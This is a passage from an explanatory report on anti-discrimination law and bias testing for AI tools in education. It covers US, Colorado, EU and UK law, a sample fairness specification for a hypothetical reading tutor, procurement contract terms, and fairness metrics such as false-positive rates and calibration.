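The final rule did not change Title VI, so intentional racial discrimination remains unlawful, including the use of a neutral-looking tool chosen to disadvantage a racial group. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where institutions still have obligations under state law, which can cover unintended effects. Staff can still sue under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, over the disparate impact of hiring software.

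Schools must also keep data that show whether they comply with Title VI, and give those data to the department on request. Nixon Peabody says that records showing a neutral rule was applied consistently can be an institution's best defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. Richey accepts in the letter that outcome data can serve as evidence, but says they "cannot substitute" for proof of intent. Schools therefore have a legal reason to keep figures by race, even though the department discourages them from acting on those figures.

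Other federal laws cover disability, sex and language. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require schools to make reasonable changes so that students with disabilities have meaningful access. A student whose tremor repeatedly sets off a proctoring alarm can ask for a different arrangement without proving that anyone meant harm. Title IX bans sex discrimination in federally funded education. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires states and districts to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers, which could matter if a district relied on an English-only tutor for children still learning English.

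The withdrawal of 118 guidance documents in December 2026 left all these statutes in place, because guidance only explains how a department reads the law and what it plans to enforce. The notice of withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register on 4 December, Modan reported, and the oldest document dated from 1979, according to Knott. Klein describes the AI document among them as guidance on "potentially problematic use of AI in instruction". Based on that description, it is more likely to be *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Education resource for schools, than the developers' guide.

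A month earlier, the Justice and Education departments had withdrawn seven other civil rights guidance documents. Their subjects included protections for English learners and for students facing racial harassment, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). Schools still have these duties but have fewer official explanations of how to meet them.

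### When adjusting a model by race is disparate treatment

An American developer who finds a racial disparity must also make sure that the fix is lawful. Under *Students for Fair Admissions*, an institution that treats individuals differently by race must show a compelling reason and use no more racial classification than that reason requires. Few policies pass this test. The Constitution applies it to public institutions, and Title VI applies it to private ones that take federal money. The legal risk of a fix depends on where in the tool race is used.

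| Change to the tool | Role of race | Likely risk under Title VI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each racial group | Decides which rule a student faces | High |
| Race as an input to the prediction | Changes an individual's score | High |
| Race used in training to even out predictions, then left out | Shapes the model, but the model never receives a student's race | Unsettled |
| More varied training data, with one model for everyone | Helps to find the fault | Low |
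| Error rates measured by race | Used only for checking | Low, but contested where the results drive discipline decisions |

Using race in an admissions model would probably be unlawful in the United States, even if it made the model more accurate, as in the study that Kizilcec and Lee report, because two applicants whose records differ only by race could receive different scores. The legality of adversarial learning, which Mangal and Pardos used to reduce gaps, is unsettled. The finished model treats identical records the same, but a challenger could argue that the developer changed the predictions in order to change racial results.

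The employment case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives some guidance on when to correct a disparity. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. By analogy, a developer that fixes a recogniser before release takes less legal risk than a school that cancels children's results afterwards because they differ by race.

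Courts have also allowed some neutral rules adopted in the hope of a more diverse result. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld an admissions policy at a selective high school that set aside places for strong students from each middle school. Application reviewers did not know the applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Education Department takes a stricter view of such policies, set out in a February 2025 letter. It lost a lawsuit over the letter and dropped its appeal, but a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it would keep interpreting Title VI as it had before, with or without the letter. The reading tutor's developer can probably collect more dialect-B speech safely, but its stated and actual aim should be accurate recognition for every child.

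### Colorado's move from prevention to notice

Unlike Title VI, Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) required developers and deployers (organisations that use a system, such as colleges) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined this to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. The duties covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about enrolment or an educational opportunity. Most deployers would have needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly check for discrimination. They would also have had to tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal to a person.

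SB 26-189 replaces these duties from 1 January 2027. It keeps the emphasis on notice, explanation, correction and human review, but drops the general duty of care, the impact assessments and the yearly check. Under the new law, an applicant turned down by an admissions algorithm could learn that software had influenced the decision and ask a person to review it. The 2024 act would also have required the college to look for patterns of discrimination across all its applicants. An applicant cannot see such patterns from the explanation of one decision, so the new law protects much less against disparate impact. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

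### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education and vocational training, these are systems intended to:

- decide on access or admission, or assign people to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a person learns next;
- assess the level of education that a person should receive or will be able to access;
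- monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

The reading tutor fits the second category because it judges each child's reading and uses the result to choose the next book. Proctoring software fits the last one. The list does not mention dropout prediction, so the status of an early warning system depends on whether it also evaluates learning or affects access to a course. An AI-writing detector clearly counts if a university uses it during a test, but the wording is less clear about essays written at home. The Act separately bans systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

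The main duties fall on the "provider", usually the vendor, and on the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What it could mean for the reading tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Find, test and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Set a limit for recognition errors and test against it |
| 10 | Provider | Use suitably representative data and examine them for bias | Check how much dialect-B speech the data contain |
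| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | Give teachers the time and authority to overrule it |
| 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Assess the effect on people's rights before first use | Identify dialect-B readers as a group at risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Find out whether the error rates hold in real classrooms |

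Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they set in advance, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Because the Act does not supply the thresholds, a provider could choose lenient ones, and a regulator would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Article 10 emphasizes feedback loops, in which a system's output influences the data it later receives. For example, a tutor might keep dialect-B readers on easy books and then learn from their slow progress.

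Article 26 gives schools duties that they cannot leave to the vendor. If a school has reason to think the tool puts students' rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Article 27 assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how students can complain. Article 72 requires a monitoring plan but does not expressly require results for each group, so a vendor could collect plenty of data and still report only averages. That would be hard to reconcile with the vendor's duties on bias under Article 10, because the monitoring is supposed to check compliance with them.

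These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act moved the date for educational systems to 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Vendors therefore have a reason to release an AI tutor before the deadline and leave its design alone, although few AI products stay unchanged for long. Replacing the language model behind a tutor could well count as a significant change.

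The amendments also made it easier to look for bias. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The amendments extend this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. Conditions still apply, including strict limits on access and reuse, and a requirement to delete the data once the work is finished. No one is required to use this permission. Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but a company whose study chatbot falls outside that category could lawfully never check it for bias.

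Older EU law also covers discriminatory effects. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies to education and bans neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a student shows facts that suggest discrimination, the institution has to disprove it. This rule mattered in a Dutch case about proctoring software. For sex, disability and religion, protection in schools depends more on each country's law.

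### Britain: indirect discrimination and the duty to check

The Equality Act 2010 covers England, Wales and Scotland; Northern Ireland has separate legislation. Under section 19, a school discriminates indirectly if it applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the school cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The protected characteristics include race, sex, disability and religion, but age does not count for school pupils. The Act sets no fixed ratio like the four-fifths rule in American employment practice.

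In Britain, an individual can bring a claim, which *Sandoval* prevents under the American regulations. The claimant also doesn't have to explain what causes the disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass before seeking promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about two-fifths of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. This principle suits AI cases well, because a student can rarely find out why a model scores one group lower. The institution can still defend the tool by justifying its use.

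A school might defend the reading tutor by arguing that daily practice helps all children and that it has too few staff to listen to each one. That argument would be weak if another recogniser worked equally well for both dialects at a similar price. The school could not give one racial group an easier pass mark, since treating pupils less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, for which the Act allows no general justification. The Act does permit proportionate "positive action" to help a disadvantaged group, such as extra reading sessions. Schools must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils, and may treat them more favourably than others.

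Public bodies, including state schools and most universities, have a further duty under section 149, called the public sector equality duty. When they make decisions, they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns what a body considers and investigates before it adopts a policy and while the policy is running, and it does not require equal outcomes.

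The Court of Appeal applied the duty to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in public places. The court found that the police had breached their duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that the police still had to meet the duty and could not delegate it.

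A British school using an AI tutor could not rely on the vendor's assurance that it was fair. The school would need the vendor's results by group, an independent test or a trial of its own. How much checking is reasonable depends on the stakes, so a university that uses software to help decide cheating cases should do more than a primary school choosing a spelling game. Data protection law allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, subject to safeguards.

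*Bridges* also shows how a check can fail. The police had examined the people the software matched to their watchlist, but the system automatically deleted the data of everyone else it scanned. Nobody could tell whether it produced false matches for a larger share of women than of men, because there was no record of how many of each it had scanned. A university that keeps records only of the students its proctoring software flags will have the same problem.

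## Turning the principle into specifications, data and contract terms

A school that must check a tool for unequal effects, as the police had to in *Bridges*, needs a definite standard to check it against. Vendors' public statements don't always supply one. In *Equity in Voice Technology*, SoapBox Labs states that reading researchers who use its speech recognition "are seeing no bias" across accents and dialects. This statement would be hard to disprove because it omits which groups the researchers compared, which errors they counted and how large a difference would count as bias. A specification supplies these details, which makes it possible to show that a tool has failed to meet the standard.

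### A specification for the reading tutor

The share of correctly read words that the hypothetical reading tutor rejects is 3% for dialect A and 9% for dialect B. A buyer who limits only that share would understate the harm, which is that a child who is ready for a harder book does not get one. The tutor moves a child to a harder book only if it counts no more than 5 errors per 100 words. If the recogniser's errors occur at random, a child who reads 100 words perfectly has about an 8% chance of staying on the easier book if she speaks dialect A, and a 90% chance if she speaks dialect B. Children who speak dialect B are therefore about eleven times as likely to be held back, although the tutor rejects their correctly read words only three times as often.

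Averages hid a similar problem in real systems. Stanford University (2020) reported a test in which five speech recognition products misunderstood an average of 35% of Black speakers' words and 19% of white speakers' words. But they got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

The specification below therefore counts children. Its numbers are illustrative.

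| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Harm | The tutor keeps a child on an easier book although she is ready for the next one |
| Groups | Speakers of dialect A, speakers of dialect B, children learning English, children with a speech impairment |
| Measure | Among children whom trained listeners judge ready to move up, the share whom the tutor holds back |
| Limit | No more than 10% in any group |
| Second limit | The tutor catches at least 80% of misread words in every group |
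| Test data | The same passages, read in ordinary classrooms by at least 200 ready children from each group, none of whose speech trained the recogniser |
| People responsible | The vendor's head of speech technology runs the test; the district's literacy director accepts or rejects the result |
| Action before purchase | The district does not buy the tutor |
| Action during use | Teachers take over decisions about moving up within two school days, and the vendor has 60 days to repair the recogniser |

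Without the second limit, a vendor could easily pass by making the tutor accept almost any sound as the right word. The tutor would then hold no one back, but children would move up to books they cannot read.

The minimum number of children matters as much as the limits. Suppose the tutor holds back 20% of all ready dialect-B speakers, twice the permitted share. If the vendor tested only 20 of them, the tutor would pass by luck about one time in five. With 200 children, it would pass less than one time in 1,000. Without a minimum, a vendor with a faulty product could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer children from the group at risk.

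The listeners also need a rule for what counts as a correctly read word. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) studied two common features of that dialect. Speakers may shorten a final pair of consonants, so that "test" sounds like "tes'", and they may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The study tested five speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the word itself, while a missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

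The recordings were interviews, so the effects may differ in size when children read aloud. Still, a vendor could upgrade its model and report a lower average error rate while the model continues to reject "tes'" as a reading of "test". The test passages should include many words like "test" and "hand", with separate results for them. Teachers must also decide beforehand whether a child who reads "she is happy" as "she happy" has skipped a word or has read the sentence in her own dialect.

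### Which groups to compare

A team can start with the ways in which the tool might plausibly fail someone.

| Characteristic | Possible problem with the reading tutor | Likely source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | It rejects normal pronunciations | Family survey or trained listener |
| Race | It makes more errors with dialects that are more common in one group | School records |
| First language | It treats an accent as misreading | School records |
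| Disability | It counts a stammer as several errors | School records, with restricted access |
| Sex | Its stories appeal more to one sex, so the other practises less | School records |
| Income | Background noise or a poor microphone at home spoils the recording | School-meal records or area statistics |
| Rurality | A slow connection cuts off the end of a sentence | School address |

This list will be incomplete if it covers only suspected causes. The claimants in *Essop* proved a disadvantage that nobody could explain, so a school should also compare the groups that discrimination law protects, even when it has no theory about why the tool would treat them differently.

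Combinations matter because a tutor might work well for most dialect-B speakers and most children with a stammer, but badly for children in both groups. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, five racial categories and yes-or-no answers for disability, learning English, low income and rurality make 160 combinations. A test with 1,600 children would average 10 in each. *Modernizing AI Fairness Analysis in Education Contexts* (Whitmer and Beiting, 2024) suggests using theory or design principles to decide which combinations to examine, or statistical methods to reduce their number. A school should choose the combinations before it sees the results, since anyone who searches all 160 will find some alarming differences by chance.

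Merging small groups gives a larger sample but can hide the children the tutor serves worst. Suppose a vendor tests 200 children who are learning English, of whom 180 speak Spanish at home and 20 speak Vietnamese. The tutor wrongly holds back 14 of the Spanish speakers and 5 of the Vietnamese speakers. The merged rate is 9.5%, which meets the 10% limit, but the rate for Vietnamese speakers is 25%.

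Five children out of 20 are too few to prove a fault, but enough to justify recording more Vietnamese speakers. If one district has no more, several districts can pool their results, or teachers can listen to each child's recordings. The vendor should report the number of children and mark the result as uncertain, because dropping the group for being small would hide a possible problem. It may have to keep that result out of public reports, where readers could work out who the children are.

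### Finding out who is in each group

A vendor often has no data on students' race, disability or dialect, and has good privacy reasons for not collecting it. Schools usually record race, sex, disability and whether a child is learning English, but they rarely record dialect. A voluntary survey can fill that gap and lets families describe themselves, but the families who answer may differ from those who don't. For example, parents who have complained about the tutor might be especially keen to reply, or might trust the school too little to do so.

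A trusted third party, such as a university, can combine the two sets of records without giving either side the combined data. The school sends the university a code for each child and a list of the groups the child belongs to. The vendor sends the same codes with the tutor's decisions. The university matches the codes, calculates the results for each group, removes figures that could identify a child and then deletes the matched file. The vendor learns how its tutor performs for disabled children without learning which children are disabled. Whitmer and Beiting point to SafeInsights, a project funded by the U.S. National Science Foundation, as a system that allows analysis without disclosing the underlying data.

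When nobody has asked families about race, an analyst can estimate it from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname, then adjusts it for where that person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents, a person there with that surname has an estimated 75% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

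Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the tutor rejects 9% of correctly read words from Black children and 3% from white children, and 80% of the children in each inferred group really belong there. The measured rates will be:

- inferred Black group: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 3% = 7.8%;
- inferred white group: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 9% = 4.2%.

A true gap of 6 percentage points appears as 3.6. If a survey of some families confirms the 80% figure, the analyst can correct for the mixing by dividing the gap by 0.6, but this also magnifies any random error. The correction fails if wrong guesses are related to the tutor's mistakes. For example, the method identifies Black families most easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If children there use dialect B more than Black children elsewhere, the tutor's error rate for the inferred group will be unusually high,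 and the gap by race could look too large. Race is also only a rough guide to dialect, so for the reading tutor even perfect guesses of race would not replace a survey or a trained listener.

American privacy law restricts all these methods. Whitmer and Beiting write that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) makes detailed student data unavailable to developers for training or testing AI. That is broadly true of a vendor acting alone, but FERPA lets a school share records with a contractor that performs a service under the school's direct control, or with an organisation that studies, on the school's behalf, how to improve instruction. An organisation doing such a study must sign a written agreement and destroy the data afterwards. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment gives parents rights over surveys that ask about family income or religion. Federal law also limits the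 use of school-meal records. In the EU, the amended AI Act permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias.

Students may still be identifiable after their names are removed. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes how a model might identify a child by combining one teacher's notes on dyslexia, an essay about a family holiday and another teacher's request for help with a letter about a divorce. Voice recordings carry a similar risk because a classmate could recognise the speaker. Whoever runs a bias test should use a limited sample and delete the recordings on a fixed date.

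### What a model can learn without group labels

Some vendors may offer to solve the problem by deleting race or dialect from their data. Suppose the tutor's developer adds a model that predicts how many books each child will finish in a year. In past records, dialect-A speakers finished 10 books and dialect-B speakers finished 6, partly because the recogniser held them back. If 80% of the children in one postal area speak dialect B, compared with 20% in a second area, children average 6.8 books in the first area and 9.2 in the second.

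A model with no information about dialect will still learn to predict slower progress in the first area. If the tutor then starts children there on easier books, it will pass the old disadvantage on to new dialect-B speakers and to their dialect-A neighbours. Deleting postal codes would not help much if the school, the language spoken at home or the child's writing style carried the same information. Dialect cannot be deleted from the recogniser's input because it is part of the sound the recogniser has to process.

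*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave language models writing in a dialect that many Black Americans speak at home. The models produced no negative statements about Black people, but they rated the writers as less intelligent and matched them to less prestigious work. A promise that a model "does not use race" covers only its inputs, so it doesn't establish whether the model's results differ by race.

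### Terms for the contract

A specification binds a vendor only if the contract includes it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), J.B. Branch proposes that American states require districts to review high-risk tools before signing. The district would publish an impact assessment with a two- or three-page summary for parents. Vendors, or preferably independent evaluators, would disclose results for subgroups, and the assessment would have to identify any subgroups that had not been tested. Stating only that a tool was "tested for bias" would not be enough. This would change ordinary practice, since according to another Federation of American Scientists article, public purchasing rarely includes AI-specific questions and agencies may not ask about bias testing at all.

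Districts would then report each year on errors, complaints and how often staff overruled the tool, with rates for different groups. Permission to use a tool would end after three years unless the evidence showed that it was accurate and educationally useful and had no "unexplained demographic disparities". The reading tutor's vendor could meet that last condition by explaining that its training data contained too little dialect-B speech, even though the explanation would not help the children. A limit like the 10% in the specification would be harder to evade.

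The proposal covers tools that affect placement, eligibility or grading. A tutor that only picks the next book might not be covered until a school used its results to assign reading groups, so the contract should list the permitted uses.

The table compares Branch's proposal with the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which Microsoft signed in September. The academy, which trains teachers to use AI, began as a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers, a union, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it asks its own partners to accept the standard's terms. The last column gives sample wording for the reading tutor.

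| Term | Federation of American Scientists | National Academy for AI Instruction | Reading tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by group | Disclosure of subgroup results | Tests across groups; disclosure of known limitations | Share held back and number of children in each group, before signing |
| Access to outputs | Access to performance records | Free export of the district's data | Each test recording, with the tutor's decision on every word |
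| Model changes | Yearly performance updates | Notice of material changes, with control over settings | 30 days' notice and a new pass on the test |
| Audit | Right to an independent audit | Outside certifications and one equity study | Yearly test by an evaluator whom the district chooses |
| Correction | Action plan after a serious incident | A "reasonable" period to fix a breach | 60 days, while teachers make the decisions |
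| Exit | Right to leave over civil rights concerns | Right to leave after an uncorrected material breach | Right to leave without a fee after a missed deadline |

Access to word-level decisions matters because a reading level alone does not show why a child stayed on the same book. *KIRA* (2026), which presents a new reading screener, reports that vendors of commercial classroom systems have not disclosed the systems' recognition methods, training or benchmark results. The screener's developers have an interest in criticising commercial products, but a school can check the claim by asking a vendor for this information.

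Notice of a model change is of little use without a test of the new model. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 prominent speech recognition systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. The gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. Between some generations of systems, the error rate for a minority accent rose by as much as 65 percentage points. The contract should therefore let the school keep the old model until the new one passes the test.

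### A bias test as a condition of purchase

Knox, who founded a company that develops digital products for Black families, wants a stricter rule under which no AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children would be eligible for a district contract until it passed a bias test. An evaluator would give the tool pieces of student work that differ only in the name and the signs of the writer's background, and compare the responses. The evaluator would also check which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it tells in full. Districts would test again while children use the product.

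The proposal is practical because most districts already check privacy before they buy software and could add the bias test to that process. It also gives vendors a strong incentive to pass. Knox writes that no state currently requires districts to run such tests. She does not specify how large a difference between responses counts as a failure. Evaluators would have to decide, because a language model can respond differently even to the same input. The reading tutor never sees a child's name, so the closest equivalent test for speech is to have children from both dialect groups read the same passage.

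Conservative critics object to the wider project of reducing bias in AI tools. The Daily Signal's *DEI's New Frontier* argues that such changes would replace accurate answers with politically correct ones. The objection does not apply to the reading specification, which requires the tutor to recognise words more accurately. It is stronger against the check on history lessons, because people disagree about what a full account includes. A district could make the accuracy test a condition of purchase and leave decisions about historical content to its normal curriculum review.

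### Microsoft's school commitments

On 2 December 2026 Microsoft published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the September standard to their contracts. Anthropic has also adopted the standard. A district that adds it can end its agreement or seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms and does not fix the breach. Districts cannot enforce the guide, because under the standard the explanatory materials that Microsoft had to produce within 90 days are not warranties.

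The equity terms are weaker than the privacy terms. A company must not deploy a tool that performs "materially worse" for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners unless it discloses the known limitations and presents a plan to fix them. The standard does not define "materially worse" or set a deadline for the fix, although it gives companies 30 days to fix the most serious security weaknesses. It covers only generative AI products designed mainly for education, so a reading tutor that only recognises speech might not be covered.

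Microsoft must fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups, and it may not choose the researchers or delay publication. This is a strength, although only the academy and the union can enforce the promise. The standard also makes testing harder because, to protect privacy, it bars companies from using student data to train or benchmark AI models, even with names removed. The researchers can use public datasets or separately authorised studies, but the company cannot routinely test its models on pupils' work. A district can still export its own data and arrange a test, so in practice much of the testing falls to the customer.

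Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's schools, told Keierleber that the standards were "a giant nothingburger" that did not address children's well-being and learning. Josh Golin of Fairplay, an online safety group, considers the protections meaningful but says in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) that schools may mistake good privacy for a reason to use a tool. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, answers that companies have a special responsibility to set standards until lawmakers act. Golin's worry also applies to equity, because a district could adopt every term in the standard without seeing an error rate for its dialect-B readers.

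### The cost to small districts and vendors

The reading specification requires recordings of 800 children. If two listeners each spend 15 minutes on every recording and earn $40 an hour, listening alone costs $16,000. A small district that buys 150 licences at $20 each would spend $3,000 on the product. These figures are illustrative, but they show why such a district cannot be expected to run its own test. It may also have fewer than 20 children in the group it is concerned about. If 40 districts shared the listening cost, each would pay $400.

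Branch recognises that rural districts often lack money and expertise and proposes that states supply training, standard contracts and an optional list of approved vendors. Some documents are easy to adapt. For example, the City of San José modelled its AI purchasing checklist on the Edtech Equity Project's guide for schools.

California has already tried central approval for reading screeners, which identify young children at risk of reading difficulties. According to CCEE's *California's New Reading Screening Tools for Early Literacy Success*, a state panel approved several products in December 2024, and districts had to screen all pupils from kindergarten to second grade each year from 2025–26. One was Amira, which its maker also sells as an AI reading tutor. LAist's *State takes another step toward mandatory testing for reading difficulties in 2025* reports that the state's largest teachers'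 union and advocates for English learners at first opposed universal screening, fearing that it would wrongly identify too many of these learners as disabled. A panel can examine that risk once for the whole state, but approving software as a screener doesn't show that it chooses books fairly as a tutor.

Strict terms can also favour large vendors. The standard that Microsoft signed calls for several outside certifications in security, privacy and AI management. Microsoft does not expect to hold the AI management certificate until the end of 2027, but the standard allows a company to sign while still working towards certification. A small company might have a better recogniser for dialect B but be unable to afford all the certificates.

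Exempting small companies from the bias test would be a poor solution, because a child held back by a start-up's tutor loses as much as one held back by Microsoft's. States could instead pay a university to keep a shared set of recordings and test any vendor's recogniser on it for a small fee. The university would have to keep some recordings secret so that vendors couldn't train their products on them. A new company could also run a small pilot in which teachers make every decision about moving up, so that it could collect evidence before its tutor could hold any child back.

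## Choosing measures of disparity and setting thresholds

The reading tutor's specification limits the share of children ready for a harder book whom the tutor keeps on an easier one. An early warning system can fail students in more than one way, so a college that buys such a system has to decide which errors to compare between groups and how large a difference to accept. These choices matter because the same predictions can pass one common fairness test and fail another.

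### One model, two groups

Suppose a model flags students who are likely to drop out of college. Group A has 1,000 students, of whom 200 will drop out (a base rate of 20%). Group B has 500 students, of whom 200 will drop out (40%). In both groups the model flags 70% of the future dropouts and 10% of the students who will finish.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts, flagged (true positives, TP) | 140 | 140 |
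| Future dropouts, missed (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 60 |
| Other students, flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 30 |
| Other students, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 270 |

Four common measures use these counts, and each answers a different question for a student.

| Measure | Formula | Student's question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all students | How likely is the model to flag someone in my group? | 22% | 34% |
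| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | If I'm going to finish, how likely is the model to flag me anyway? | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | If I'm going to drop out, how likely is the model to miss me? | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | If the model flags me, how likely is it to be right? | 64% | 82% |

Equal opportunity is a standard that requires the model to catch the same share of future dropouts in each group, which is the same as requiring equal false-negative rates. Haupt, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education*, give a general formula for the gap. Applied to this model, it is:

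|P(flagged | will drop out, group A) − P(flagged | will drop out, group B)| = |70% − 70%| = 0

Equalised odds is stricter and requires equal false-positive rates as well. The model meets both standards.

A vendor's claim of equal opportunity is ambiguous unless the vendor states which outcome it counts as positive. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts "predicted to succeed" as positive, so a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list is a false positive in that study but a false negative in the tables above. Under the study's labels, equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly predicts success for students who will finish. A model could pass that test while missing far more future dropouts in one group than in another.

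### Flag rates and the four-fifths rule

The flag-rate ratio is the lower flag rate divided by the higher one, here 22 / 34, or 0.65. Such ratios are usually judged against the four-fifths rule from American hiring. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller difference may also count if it is significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010, 2024).

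The model fails this standard. If a flag brings help, group A seems to get too little of it. But a perfect model, which flagged every future dropout and nobody else, would fail by even more, because it would flag 20% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.5.

The result also depends on which outcome counts as being selected. In hiring, being selected is desirable. When a flag brings suspicion, the desirable outcome is not being flagged, which happens to 78% of group A and 66% of group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, so the same model passes. If exam software flags 1% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio of the rates at which students are not flagged is 0.98, even though the second group is flagged at three times the rate of the first.

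A college could also reach four-fifths without improving the model, either by flagging 52 more students in group A or by removing the flags from 33 students in group B. If those 33 were typical of group B's flagged students, about 27 of them would be future dropouts who no longer got a call from an adviser.

The racial-balancing objection to the old Title VI rule has also been raised against the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional and calls their approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The qualification matters because the guidelines let an employer keep a test with unequal results after validating it.

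The rule covers employment, not how colleges treat students, and it may soon be withdrawn even for employment. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. A college can still use a ratio of 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof that a model is fair or unfair.

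### Precision and calibration

In the example, more than a third of group A's flags are wrong, compared with fewer than a fifth of group B's. An adviser who notices this may take group A's flags less seriously, and some of the 140 students who need her help might not get it.

Calibration applies to the risk scores behind the flags. A model is calibrated for both groups if, for every score s:

P(drops out | score s, group A) = P(drops out | score s, group B) = s

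The student wants to know whether a risk score of 30% means a 30% risk for someone in her group. If students with that score have a 20% risk in one group and a 45% risk in another, an adviser has a reason to treat them differently.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose the college flags everyone whose risk exceeds 50%. If most flagged students in group A have scores near 55% and most in group B have scores near 80%, precision will differ between the groups even though the scores are calibrated.

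Calibration also does not show that a model can tell one student from another. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B had the predicted outcome, a model that gave every student their group's rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 30%, it would flag everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

### Why the measures conflict

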